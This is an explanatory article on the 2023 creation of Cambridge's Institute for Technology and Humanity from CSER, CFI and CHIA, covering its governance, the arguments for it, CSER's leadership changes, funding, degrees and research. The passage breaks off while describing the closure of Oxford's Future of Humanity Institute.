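# Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity: the joining of CSER and CFI, and its effect on existential-risk research

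## What Cambridge joined together in 2023, and what stayed separate

The Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) is a research and teaching institute at the University of Cambridge. It opened on 21 November 2023, when the university brought three existing research centres together under it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) works on risks that could cause human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) studies the nature, ethics and social effects of artificial intelligence. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), the youngest of the three, studies and develops AI systems. Stephen Cave, a philosopher who also headed CFI, became the institute's director.

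The university announced all this in a long news story, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, which profiled Cave and a senior figure from each centre. Cave spoke at the launch, as did the astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER, and Gillian Tett, the *Financial Times* journalist and provost of King's College. In its account of the evening, *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023), CSER called itself one of the "founding centres".

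BBC News' *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity* reported that Cambridge had set up a new centre for AI and technology. Little of the institute was new, as the current work the article listed, such as design toolkits for ethical AI and research on how volcanoes affect global communications, came from centres between one and eleven years old.

### Three centres of different ages

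Huw Price, then Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, founded CSER with Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a software entrepreneur who co-founded Skype. They announced it in 2012, which is often given as its founding year. However, the University of Cambridge described CSER as "established in 2015" in *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), its October 2024 advertisement for a new head of the centre.

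The reason may be that the founders made their plan public in 2012, but CSER began to hire researchers in numbers in 2015. In March 2015, *New research vacancies at CSER* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2015) advertised up to four full-time postdoctoral posts on a project called Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk. That October the centre advertised four more posts, to begin in January 2016, on subjects that included how to evaluate such risks and whether cost-benefit analysis can cope with them (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2015). CSER's research has since settled into biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI, and the general problem of managing extreme technological risk.

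The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has depended on grants with end dates. In 2019 it advertised a public-policy research job, *Research Associate/Senior Research Associate in Public Policy for Global Risk (Fixed Term)*, with funding only until 30 November 2022. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that funds work on large-scale risks, recorded a $1 million grant on its page *University of Cambridge* and wrote that its support had allowed CSER to fund a five-year post for a director, the historian Matthew Connelly, from July 2023. Connelly had been in the job for about four months when the institute opened.

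CFI grew out of CSER. In December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) announced a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, for a proposal developed with CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. He said the new centre would build on CSER's work on the risks of high-level AI and set it in a wider context, with themes such as different kinds of intelligence and autonomous weapons. Price, a co-founder of CSER, became CFI's director. But the plan from the start was for two organisations. CSER announced in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) that CFI would be "a stand-alone centre", though the two would collaborate extensively.

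CFI opened in October 2016 with a £10 million grant. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* included among its projects the value alignment problem (how to make an AI system's aims match those of people) and the prospects for regulating autonomous weapons. The university's announcement did not say what period the grant covered, but *Pioneering intelligent futures*, published by Price's college, Trinity College, Cambridge, described a programme of research "over the next decade". Spread evenly over ten years, the grant comes to £1 million a year, for a collaboration that Cambridge led with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) includes Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) among the Oxford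 partners. By November 2023, CFI's master's course in AI ethics and society was entering a fourth year, and the centre had just launched a nine-month, full-time master's degree (MPhil) in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms.

CHIA was founded in 2022, according to *Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), University of Cambridge*, its entry in Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a national directory of research organisations. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI's *Official launch event* (2023) gives the official launch date as 8 February 2023. The university called all three centres "established" when it announced the institute, only nine months after CHIA's launch.

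CHIA's director is Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Her first co-directors were Per Ola Kristensson, an engineer, and John Suckling, a specialist in psychiatric brain imaging. Craig Brierley's *Cambridge research centre puts people at the heart of AI* quotes Suckling on the centre's plans. One of the centre's doctoral students was working on "eye typing", which lets people with motor disabilities write by moving their gaze. Korhonen wanted language models to serve the next thousand languages after the major ones. In October 2023, five weeks before the institute opened, The National reported in *Google to fund new AI research centre at University of Cambridge* that Google was backing CHIA. The student newspaper Varsity described Google as the centre's first funding partner and said it was giving an unrestricted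 grant, with support for a postdoctoral fellowship.

Most members of the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) hold their main jobs elsewhere in Cambridge. In late 2026 its *About Us* page listed 18 doctoral students and about thirty associated academics, in fields from music to civil engineering.

### Where the centres sat before

The move into a humanities institute was a smaller change for CSER and CFI than it sounds. In October 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) described CSER as "housed in" the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), an older interdisciplinary centre. CRASSH's *About CSER* presents it as one of the centre's projects, and CRASSH's *Haydn Belfield* lists a CSER administrator as CRASSH staff from January 2017 to June 2018. CRASSH also sponsored CFI. Price said in 2015 that such an ambitious proposal could not have succeeded without CRASSH's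 "vision and expertise".

CRASSH and the institute both belong to the School of Arts and Humanities, one of the six Schools into which Cambridge groups its faculties and departments. CSER therefore moved from one body in that School to another, if it was still with CRASSH in the years just before 2023, for which the public record is thinner.

The change was greater for CHIA, which had begun as a university-wide centre with researchers from all six Schools. It announced that it had "moved homes". The centre, which builds computer vision systems and robots, now reported administratively to the School that runs the faculties of Classics and Divinity.

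### One office and three research programmes

When recruiting someone to run the new institute's accounts, the University of Cambridge (2024) said that it "functions like a department" within the School. The university also described the institute as "currently" home to three centres, which implies that centres could join or leave.

The heads of the centres help to run the institute. In the October 2024 advertisement, the university gave CSER's director a place on ITH's Executive Management Board. It also expected the director to raise money, develop projects and secure the centre's "longevity" within the university. Those are the duties of someone running a separate organisation, and they imply that the institute had not taken responsibility for keeping CSER solvent.

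An institute manager leads the professional staff and handles day-to-day administration. The University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026) lists the manager's responsibilities as budgets, recruitment, buildings, grant management, committees and communications. The manager reports to the Deputy Secretary of the School and oversees spending of about £6 million a year. The post is permanent, unlike many of the research jobs it supports.

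CFI's office seems to have served as the institute's at first. An undated staff chart, the University of Cambridge's *School of Arts and Humanities*, lists CFI email accounts as the contact addresses for the institute's director and manager. The chart must be older than October 2024, because it names a head of School who left then. It also gives the institute and each of the three centres a separate box.

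In May 2026 the institute's staff directory, *People*, had 53 entries, most labelled with the name of a centre. Its subsection for researchers and teachers, *Academic staff*, had 27. All three centres officially share the institute's premises at 16 Mill Lane, although in July 2026 the national directory still gave CHIA's contact address as the Old Schools, the university's administrative headquarters.

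Research remains with the centres. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* describes the institute's research as "spread across" them and gives each a separate subject. The institute also offers its degrees "through its centres". For instance, CSER runs the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, and CFI runs the one in AI ethics. Each centre also has its own name, website and director.

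### Whether "merger" is the right word

Cambridge did not merge its centres in the usual sense, because they continued to exist separately. Those involved described the change in different ways at the time. The university wrote of "integrating" the three. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI wrote of an "umbrella structure" within which the centres would continue work in their respective areas, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity used the same sentence in its launch notice. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) said it had joined its "sister centres". Dorian Peters, an associate director of CFI, came closest to describing a full merger when she told the university's news office of her hope that "we can integrate all the centres even more".

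The institute is better described as an umbrella for research, but its administration is closer to a merger, because one manager now oversees money, hiring and space for everyone. Even the administration is only partly merged, since CHIA has kept its own coordinator, grants coordinator and finance administrator. Some jobs serve both CHIA and the wider institute. For example, the person hired for the University of Cambridge's *Postgraduate Programme Coordinator (Full Time or Part Time, Fixed Term)* post, advertised in May 2026, would train the institute's postgraduate administrators and also manage CHIA's.

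CSER continued to exist as a centre after 2023, although descriptions of it as having "merged" that year may suggest otherwise. Its separate name does not guarantee separate control, because an institute that manages recruitment and budgets can shape a centre's work without changing its name.

### From one director to two

Cave led the institute alone at first, and the School's chart names only him as its director. By March 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity listed both Cave and Korhonen as co-directors. The change dates from 2024, according to *Anna Korhonen* (2025), her membership page at Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars. The university does not seem to have announced it, so the month and the reasons are unclear.

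Both co-directors of the institute also lead centres whose subject is AI. Korhonen still directs CHIA, and Cave is academic director of CFI, where by May 2026 he shared the leadership with an executive director, Rachel Adams. Neither co-director comes from CSER, which has changed directors since the launch. The university attached a seat on the management board to the post of CSER director, now held by Sonja Amadae. The titles alone do not show that CSER has less say than the other centres over money or jobs.

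### The formal decision

Cambridge publishes its constitutional business in an official gazette, the *Cambridge University Reporter*. No decision founding the institute has been found there, although one may exist in an issue that is hard to search. The closest record found is the annual report of the General Board, which oversees academic policy, printed a year after the launch (Cambridge University Reporter, 2024). The board did not mention the new institute in its account of the year's main strategic business. The name appears only in a list of new degrees, which places the MPhil in Human-Inspired AI under the "Institute of Technology and Humanity" and the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience directly under CSER.

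Two weeks later the board treated another institute differently, formally proposing in the Cambridge University Reporter's *Report of the General Board on the establishment of a Department* (2024) to replace the Bennett Institute, a public-policy centre, with a full department. The most likely explanation is that ITH is not constitutionally a department, even though it functions like one and the university's admissions office lists it among departments. Grouping existing centres inside a School may not have needed a formal proposal. Alternatively, approval may have come in the academic year before the launch, which the board's 2023–24 report would not have covered.

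## The case for a single institute

Cambridge does not seem to have published a business case for the institute, a document comparing the costs and benefits of joining the centres with those of keeping them separate. The public argument comes mainly from what the institute's leaders told journalists and the university's news office in November 2023.

Deborah Prentice, Cambridge's Vice-Chancellor, made the most general argument, saying the institute was a response to the challenge of ensuring that technologies do not "exceed and overwhelm human capacities and human needs". That is a good reason to study technology, but all three centres already did. The people running the institute and its centres gave more specific reasons.

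### Lessons from past technologies

Cave argued that earlier waves of technology had raised incomes and allowed more people to live than ever before. But he said the last industrial revolution had also fuelled communism, fascism and colonial expansion, and had produced the greenhouse gases that now threaten the biosphere. He warned BBC News that technology could provoke "the collapse of democracy and all-out war". He thought people in countries like the UK had grown used to rapid technical change but still found it hard to imagine losing their peace and prosperity.

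Cave did not think disaster was inevitable. He said that nuclear energy, which threatens to destroy humanity, could also prove essential to solving the climate crisis. To steer new technologies towards better outcomes, he wanted historians, AI engineers and experts in social structures to work together, with philosophers helping them understand each other.

This argument justifies an institute only if history offers lessons specific enough to apply to new technologies and researchers can apply them better together than in separate centres. Cave gave examples of technologies that caused upheaval, but none of scholars who prevented it. The university mentioned two Cambridge philosophers who had responded to new technologies, Bertrand Russell on nuclear disarmament and Onora O'Neill on bioethics. But these examples show what individual thinkers can do, and provide little evidence about institutes.

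The centres already had much of this mixture of disciplines. The 2015 plan for CFI included computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists, and CSER had hired Connelly, a historian, before the institute opened. The institute mainly added CHIA's engineers.

At the launch, the university promised major strands of research on lessons from Covid-19, the misuse of generative AI, and "emotion-enhanced AI". The Institute for Technology and Humanity has since announced other projects, including a Digital Wellbeing Observatory and AI for Social Good in June 2026. It is unclear whether either involves more than one centre.

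### Engineers working beside ethicists

Korhonen thought people were building too much AI without its users in mind. She said that scientists and engineers had dominated the field, and that people trained in the humanities and the social and cognitive sciences should have more influence on what gets built. The institute would put CHIA's engineers beside the researchers at CFI and CSER.

This is a better argument for a single institute than Cave's, because it describes something that CFI and CSER could not easily do by themselves. It holds only if the two groups meet often and the ethicists give advice early enough to change a design. CHIA would also have to need CFI and CSER, although it already had members from all six of Cambridge's Schools. The most convincing evidence would be an AI system that CHIA's engineers built differently because of a colleague at CFI or CSER, but neither CHIA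 nor the institute seems to have published such an example.

CHIA's most recent formal partnership is a three-year agreement with a science and policy centre at Caltech, announced in November, with plans for student exchanges and joint research (CHIA, 2026). The two already worked together through a laboratory on climate and "social intelligence". CHIA said that Caltech would bring expertise in AI alignment, among other subjects, and a Caltech co-director hoped to compare how Europe and the US regulate AI. CFI, which is in the same institute as CHIA, works on both alignment and regulation. CHIA can therefore find partners on these subjects without sharing an institute with them, though it may also work with the other centres in its institute, since colleagues there can collaborate without signing an agreement.

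Dorian Peters of CFI said that academia could be "riddled with tribalism", but that her colleagues at the centre automatically respected methods different from their own. She hoped the institute would extend this respect to all three centres and "almost model a kind of productive pluralism".

Peters's own job was an example of what Korhonen wanted. She is a designer who turns the ideas of CFI's philosophers and social scientists into tools for industry, and she spent two days a week at Imperial College London helping engineers use CFI's work. But this arrangement came from CFI's original partnership with Imperial, and the culture she praised was CFI's, before the institute had done anything. Her experience is good evidence that pluralism can work at CFI, but weaker evidence that it would spread to centres with different subjects and funders.

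### A research base for regulation

Cave's other argument was that governments needed "a proper research base" for their work on AI. He praised the UK's AI summit, held earlier that month, and the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, but said both needed this base. He said regulators had to understand how AI might work in five or ten years or risk "regulating redundant technology".

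For this to hold, researchers would have to predict AI progress well enough for regulators to act on their predictions, and regulators would have to listen. Predicting progress over that period is difficult. According to the university's launch story, ChatGPT gained 100 million active users within sixty days. Researchers at Cambridge had already tried to get around the problem by looking for warning signs instead of predicting dates. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a paper by Cremer and Whittlestone listed in AI:FAR's *Research themes*, described milestones that might signal an approaching breakthrough in AI. It won the best paper award at a 2020 workshop on measuring AI progress.

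There is some evidence that policymakers listen to the centres. In July 2026 the institute reported on CFI members at an EU scientific panel. CFI also trains people who go on to work in government. One 2023–24 student credits its MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms with helping to secure a full-time job at the AI Safety Institute. However, these are CFI's achievements, and that student's course began before the institute opened. The university said at the launch that some of the centres' researchers were already contributing to policy discussions on AI and biological warfare. The case for more research to guide regulation is strong, but it is not clear why that research needed a new institute.

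### Degrees

The university planned to add master's and doctoral programmes on the ethics of technology and human-centred robotics. Korhonen said CHIA's students would learn about algorithms from their own centre and benefit from the other centres' expertise in ethics. She thought this would prepare them for research or industry.

Teaching has grown more visibly than anything else since the launch. By September 2026 the University of Cambridge listed seven courses under the institute, five of which appear to date from after it opened. In August 2024 CHIA announced an MPhil and a PhD in Human-Inspired AI (CHIA, 2024). It then advertised for two fixed-term assistant professors to lead them, with the first students due in October 2025. CFI has added a PhD in AI and Society, listed to start in October 2027. CSER has its own MPhil and PhD.

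CFI's two older degrees predate the institute, which suggests that a centre could teach without it. The part-time master's in AI ethics, run with the university's Institute of Continuing Education, was due to take its first students in October 2021, according to Varsity's *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence*. Ganesh (2022), who taught at CFI, advertised the full-time MPhil to an internet researchers' mailing list in December 2022.

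But CFI did need help from other parts of the university. In 2025 the admissions pages for the Institute for Technology and Humanity and its centres still listed both master's courses under the Faculty of Philosophy, whose Degree Committee monitored their academic standards. By late 2026 the university listed them under the institute. The centres' degrees now have a common home that specialises in their subject, which may be one of the institute's practical benefits. It is unclear whether the institute has also taken over responsibility for academic standards.

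Korhonen hoped the centres would do more than share an institute. That hope requires CFI and CSER to help teach CHIA's students, and the university's descriptions of the degrees show little sign of this. The university promises that students on CHIA's MPhil will gain a critical perspective on the governance and ethics of AI, but does not mention the other two centres. Its description of the PhD refers to joint supervision with "other units of the University", again without naming CFI or CSER. CHIA's *PhD in Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* lists CHIA's own directors and teachers first among the supervisors.

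CFI also relies mainly on its own staff. They supervise its MPhil dissertations, although researchers from elsewhere in Cambridge teach some of the modules. The course overlaps with CSER's work in covering catastrophic and existential risks from AI. CFI also recommends a technical module on how AI systems work. Its students can attend lectures and seminars across the institute, which is the clearest example of shared teaching so far.

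The centres have hired teachers separately too. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professorship in AI and Ethical Design*, due to start in September 2025, was to involve teaching CFI's two master's courses and helping to develop new ones. CFI was recruiting an assistant professor in the social science of AI at the same time. Neither CFI's advertisement nor CHIA's mentioned teaching for another centre.

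### Joint research before the institute

The Centre for Human-Inspired AI gave the most practical reason for the change, saying that a common structure would help the centres combine their strengths and start new collaborations. The School of Arts and Humanities used almost the same words about the Institute for Technology and Humanity in its research strategy, *Humanising Our Digital Futures*. The institute's *About* page adds that "co-locating" the centres fosters collaboration.

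This argument assumes that something had made joint work difficult, such as distance, separate budgets or grant-sharing rules. None of the three bodies identified such an obstacle. Gillian Tett also suggested at the launch that sharing an institute would not be enough. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, she said complex missions need excellent communication and close collaboration between researchers.

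The best test of the case for a single institute is AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a research programme on the long-term effects of AI and how to govern it. AI:FAR describes itself as a collaboration between CFI and CSER. It studies how AI might develop, looks for measures that would help across a range of possible futures, and works with governments and companies to put them into practice.

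AI:FAR does not seem to have published a founding date, but it was active by 2020, three years before the institute opened. The "recent work" on its research page includes several papers and events from that year, with screenshots dated 20 November 2020. CFI's *AI*, which covers the same programme, lists Jess Whittlestone among its researchers and dates her CFI fellowship to 2018 to 2021.

In a 2020 paper from the collaboration, Shahar Avin of CSER, Whittlestone and José Hernández-Orallo of CFI, and others matched safety problems in AI with the kinds of AI system in which they arise. These problems included attacks that trick a system into making mistakes. Avin and others in the programme also contributed to *Towards Trustworthy AI*, a report by many institutions on how AI developers could let outsiders check their claims about safety.

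The programme's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had close ties to both centres. *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), lists his earlier roles at CSER as founding executive director and, from 2021 to 2023, acting director. He is now an associate director of CFI and a research affiliate of CSER. He also developed the original proposal for CFI while working at CSER.

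CSER and CFI therefore did not need an institute to work together. The institute may still have made it easier, especially for researchers without Ó hÉigeartaigh's connections. Testing this would require a count of the centres' joint papers and grants before and after 2023, and none seems to exist. AI:FAR also provides little evidence about CHIA, which was not a partner in the programme and did not share the other centres' history. If the institute has made a large difference to joint research, it has most likely done so between CHIA and the other two centres, though there is little published evidence of this so far.

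The same is true of shared jobs. Ó hÉigeartaigh is the clearest example of a researcher with roles at both CSER and CFI, and his links to both are older than the institute.

### Possible reasons that Cambridge did not give

CFI's main grant was running out, which may have been one motive for creating the institute, though no published document gives it as a reason. Armstrong (2017), in *AI*, described the grant as lasting ten years, which would put its end in about 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, said the founders would try to build "longer-lasting funding" on top of it. The institute opened with about three years of the grant left, which would have been a sensible time to look for a more secure arrangement.

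There is better evidence that Cambridge wanted the centres' work to last. The aims in the School's research strategy include "generating sustainable infrastructures" and developing its digital programmes over the long term. These aims also cover Cambridge Digital Humanities, which is not part of the institute, so they do not explain why Cambridge joined these three centres in particular.

Joining the institute did not make the centres financially secure. In *The Institute for Technology and Humanity*, the University of Cambridge asks the public for donations to continue the institute's research. Martin Rees seems to have thought CSER's future was still uncertain after 2023. When a donor later endowed a professorship at CSER, Rees called the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University", according to Cambridge in America's *Carl Feinberg*.

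Cambridge may also have wanted to save money by giving three centres one administration, but the university has not published any estimate of savings. When it advertised the institute manager's job in 2026, it wrote of supporting the institute's "continued growth" and did not mention cutting costs.

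## Existential-risk research since the institute opened

Any effect the institute has had on existential-risk research at Cambridge should be easiest to see at CSER, the only one of its three centres devoted to the subject. CSER has changed directors since the launch and started teaching its own degrees, and a donor has endowed a professorship there. But much of this began before the institute opened or would probably have happened without it.

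### Three directors in two years

Matthew Connelly took over as CSER's director in July 2023 from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the interim director. CSER announced the change in *New CSER Director*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to CSER, Martin Rees expected Connelly to give "a major stimulus to CSER's wide-ranging work". The Future of Life Institute reported that without its grant, CSER could not have recruited a director of Connelly's calibre.

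The grant had helped create a five-year job, but Connelly stayed for only eighteen months. CSER's profile page, *Matthew Connelly*, gives January 2025 as the end of his term. He left to become Vice Dean for AI Initiatives at Columbia University, where he was already a professor, and planned to remain on CSER's advisory board.

His successor's job was much less secure. In October 2024 the University of Cambridge advertised it, full-time or part-time, initially for one year. The university called it an "interim position" that would allow time to make the case for a permanent one, on condition that CSER's new master's degree succeeded. The year was to begin in January 2025 and the first students were not due until October, so the university would have had only about three months of teaching to judge by. Neither CSER nor the Future of Life Institute seems to have explained why the term was cut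 from five years to one, or what happened to any money left from the grant.

S. M. (Sonja) Amadae, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025, according to *Sonja Amadae* (Institute for Technology and Humanity). She studies nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. She was already a CSER research affiliate and had written about machine learning and nuclear weapons with Shahar Avin, a researcher there.

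Amadae was still director in June 2026, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Professor S. M. Amadae*. A one-year term would have ended in March, so the university either extended her appointment or gave her a longer one from the start. It does not seem to have said which, or whether the post is now permanent.

### The Feinberg professorship

Carl Feinberg made his fortune in software and has long supported theoretical physics. He learned about CSER from his friend Rees. Feinberg thinks disasters are inevitable and worries, for instance, that a flood or solar flare could cut off electricity to a whole region. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, he said he hoped his gift would let CSER continue its work and "maybe even expand its scope somewhat".

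The gift was a "multi-million-dollar endowment" for a new post at CSER, the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk. The university has not published the exact sum. Income from invested capital pays for an endowed professorship, so the post can continue after any particular grant runs out, which is why Rees saw the gift as a step towards making CSER permanent. He also said that only a few places in the world do this kind of work, and that the risks are growing.

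However, one professorship does not pay for a research centre. Amadae called the gift "a springboard" and hoped it would attract others of the same size. In September 2026 the University of Cambridge was still asking the public to donate to CSER on its fundraising page, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

The university does not seem to have appointed anyone to the chair. In May 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity listed Amadae as Professor of International and Global History, although Amadae is a political scientist. The title may be left over from the entry for Connelly, who teaches that subject at Columbia. Until someone holds the chair, the gift improves CSER's prospects more than its research.

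### A degree in global risk

The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* (2024) described CSER's MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience as the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. CSER looked for similar courses elsewhere and found none, according to its *Seeking supervisors for the new MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience*. The first students were due to start in October 2025, and in late 2026 the university was taking applications for October 2027.

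One core module surveys risk and resilience across different parts of the world, and the other covers themes such as inequality, gender and the environment. Students choose further modules in subjects such as biosecurity, disaster risk, nuclear security and AI. They also do a two-term group exercise. The University of Cambridge wants them to learn about "the pitfalls of irresponsible practices" as well as the field's methods, which seems sensible because much of the subject concerns events that have never happened.

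CSER needed new staff to teach all this. In July 2024 the University of Cambridge advertised for two assistant professors, with twelve days to apply. It advertised the same posts again that September in *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)* (2024). The two would design the course and do most of the teaching, and would also raise money for research and publish it. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists Charlotte Hammer, previously a research affiliate, as an assistant professor specialising in health security.

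The university then advertised for another assistant professor, with applications closing in February 2026. Its listing, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, called the MPhil "popular" but gave no student numbers. The decision to hire another teacher is better evidence that the course was doing well.

CSER now offers a PhD. The University of Cambridge expects students on the programme to attend a weekly seminar where researchers present unfinished work. The degree lets CSER train its own researchers, although those who want to stay will still need funding for their jobs.

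The teaching posts have not solved that problem. The first two came with four-year contracts, and the third was initially funded for three years. Neither term is much longer than the one CSER advertised for a public-policy post in 2019.

### Research and staff

In 2022, the last full year before the institute opened, CSER produced 24 publications. They included *Climate Endgame*, on catastrophic climate change, and a paper on preparing for huge volcanic eruptions. CSER does not seem to have published a comparable total for any later year, so it is unclear whether its output has risen or fallen.

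An independent count of the papers would be difficult because the total would depend heavily on whether it included papers by CSER's research affiliates. In January 2025 CSER listed 18 full-time staff, ten of them researchers, and 26 research affiliates, many of whom worked mainly for other organisations.

During the institute's first year, CSER's news from January to March 2024 covered how to test AI systems, the role of computing power in AI governance, and resettlement after a volcanic eruption in Goma. CSER also announced that the historian Yuval Harari had joined as a research fellow. That September it held a two-day conference, which it recorded in *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024* (2024). CSER had held an earlier conference in the series in 2022, so the series continued after the institute opened.

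SJ Beard's *Existential Hope*, one of two notable books from 2025 and 2026, came out in autumn 2025. Beard was a senior research associate at CSER in January 2025 and has since become a research affiliate of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, according to the Foresight Institute's page *SJ Beard*.

The other is a free textbook, *Nuclear Weapons, Planetary Risks, and Human Consequences*, which Amadae and colleagues at CSER and Helsinki launched in May 2026 with an open online course. It covers alliances, possible cyber-attacks on warhead facilities, and the public's role in nuclear decisions. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, Amadae said leaders might have only about 15 minutes to make a nuclear decision and could default to AI systems, some of which tend to favour rapid escalation. She also argued that Britain may have violated the Nuclear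 Non-Proliferation Treaty by reacquiring American nuclear bombs.

The textbook is mainly for public education, whereas CSER's best-known papers of 2022 reported research to other scientists. Two books are too few to show that the centre has shifted from research to public education.

Nuclear war has become a more prominent subject under Amadae, but CSER has continued to work on other risks. In summer 2026 it was recruiting a researcher on environmental catastrophes for a post funded by the Grantham Foundation until September 2028, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*. Hammer's appointment added a teacher in health security.

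Another new post was less directly about catastrophe. CSER (2026) sought a researcher to work mostly with local and combined authorities on Evidence Exchange, a programme to help civil servants find and use academic research. Much of the work could help councils with more ordinary problems, but CSER still asked applicants to be enthusiastic about reducing global catastrophic risk.

CSER may have lost some of its role in AI research. When Connelly was appointed, CSER said that Ó hÉigeartaigh would stay at the centre and concentrate on AI governance and safety. By January 2025 it listed him among its alumni, though he still led AI:FAR, and he is now at CFI. The alumni also included John Burden, who had presented a framework for measuring AI systems in February 2024. But Avin remained at CSER, and AI is part of the MPhil. Without figures for spending or staff time on each risk, it is hard to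 tell how much CSER's focus has shifted.

A sample by surname gives a rough idea of staff turnover. In January 2025, CSER listed eleven full-time staff with surnames beginning with A, B or C. Only two of them, Avin and the institute's manager, were in the institute's directory in May 2026. This looks like a large loss, but the directory may have been incomplete, since one of the missing nine, CSER's administrative assistant, had signed an email for the centre a month earlier.

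People have also moved in the other direction. Alexandru Marcoci, whom CSER listed as a former researcher in January 2025, was recruiting for Evidence Exchange at the centre by April 2026. CSER has probably had a lot of turnover, which is normal for a centre that relies on fixed-term posts and does not show that the research team has shrunk.

### How much the institute caused

The institute had little to do with CSER's changes of director. Connelly started the job before the institute launched, with a donor helping to pay for it, and left for a post at another university. Amadae had worked with CSER's researchers before she applied. The institute may have influenced the decision to limit her job to one year, but CSER's need to raise its own money is a simpler explanation.

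Feinberg's gift came from his friendship with Rees and their talks with Connelly. The University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation* credited CSER's former and current directors, the university's fundraisers and its American fundraising arm, Cambridge in America. It placed the new post "within CSER in the School of Arts and Humanities" and did not mention the institute. Feinberg did not give CSER's place in a larger body as a reason for his gift, though it might have made CSER a safer choice for a donor.

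Much of the new research also exists because outside funders are paying for it. The Grantham Foundation is funding the environmental post, and UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funding agency, is funding Evidence Exchange. The stronger emphasis on nuclear war fits Amadae's expertise, and CSER's partner on the textbook came through her links with Helsinki.

Changes in funding across the field probably mattered too, although their effect on CSER is hard to trace. The philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency company, was briefly a major funder of work on global catastrophic risk before FTX collapsed in 2022, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2022). The loss of that funding may have made universities and individual donors more important to the field. The day after the institute's launch, the government announced £10 million for research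 on extreme risks. CSER welcomed the money but did not say it expected to receive any.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's move to CFI is harder to explain. Placing CSER and CFI in one institute could have encouraged them to divide the work, with CFI concentrating on AI and CSER on other dangers, but neither centre seems to have announced such a plan. He also had ties to CFI before the institute opened, so he could easily have moved there without it.

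The institute's effect on administration is much clearer. By January 2025 CSER's coordinator was also the institute's deputy manager. The wording of job advertisements also changed. In 2024 CSER was the body that "seeks to appoint" assistant professors, but for the 2026 post the institute was seeking someone to "join" CSER. This may be only a change of wording, or the institute may have gained more say over whom CSER hired. It is also unclear whether sharing administrators has given CSER's researchers more time for their work.

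The MPhil is the most likely example of the institute changing what CSER does. When the university advertised the first teaching posts, it said the institute already had two postgraduate programmes and was setting up another alongside CSER's. It promised the new teachers guidance from this wider community and expected them to contribute to the institute's educational strategy. This suggests that the centres planned their degrees partly together.

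CSER might have started a degree without the institute, as CFI had done before it existed, and the university has not said who first proposed the MPhil. But the institute probably made the degree easier to set up, which could matter beyond teaching because the university had made a permanent director's post depend on the MPhil's success.

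## How staff and outside observers judged the centres

Few people seem to have published assessments of the Institute for Technology and Humanity itself. Its leaders praised it at the launch, but they had helped to create it. Press coverage relied on some of the same people. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, for example, pointed its readers to Stephen Cave's interviews with BBC News and The Times.

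The reason for this silence is unclear. Staff may be content, may think the change too administrative to write about, or may be reluctant to criticise their employer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has worked at both CSER and CFI, wrote in April 2024 that he was "somewhat constrained" in what he could say about whether the two centres had been good or bad.

He was taking part in an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money. The argument is the fullest public dispute about the Cambridge centres. The institute was five months old by then, but the argument was about CSER, CFI and how such centres should deal with universities. It began with the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford.

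### How FHI ended

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2005, with enough money for three years. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring or raising funds. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Unlike CSER, FHI was not short of money. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, gave it £13.3 million, then the biggest donation in the faculty's history. Much of this went unspent because the faculty could process few new hires and later froze hiring.

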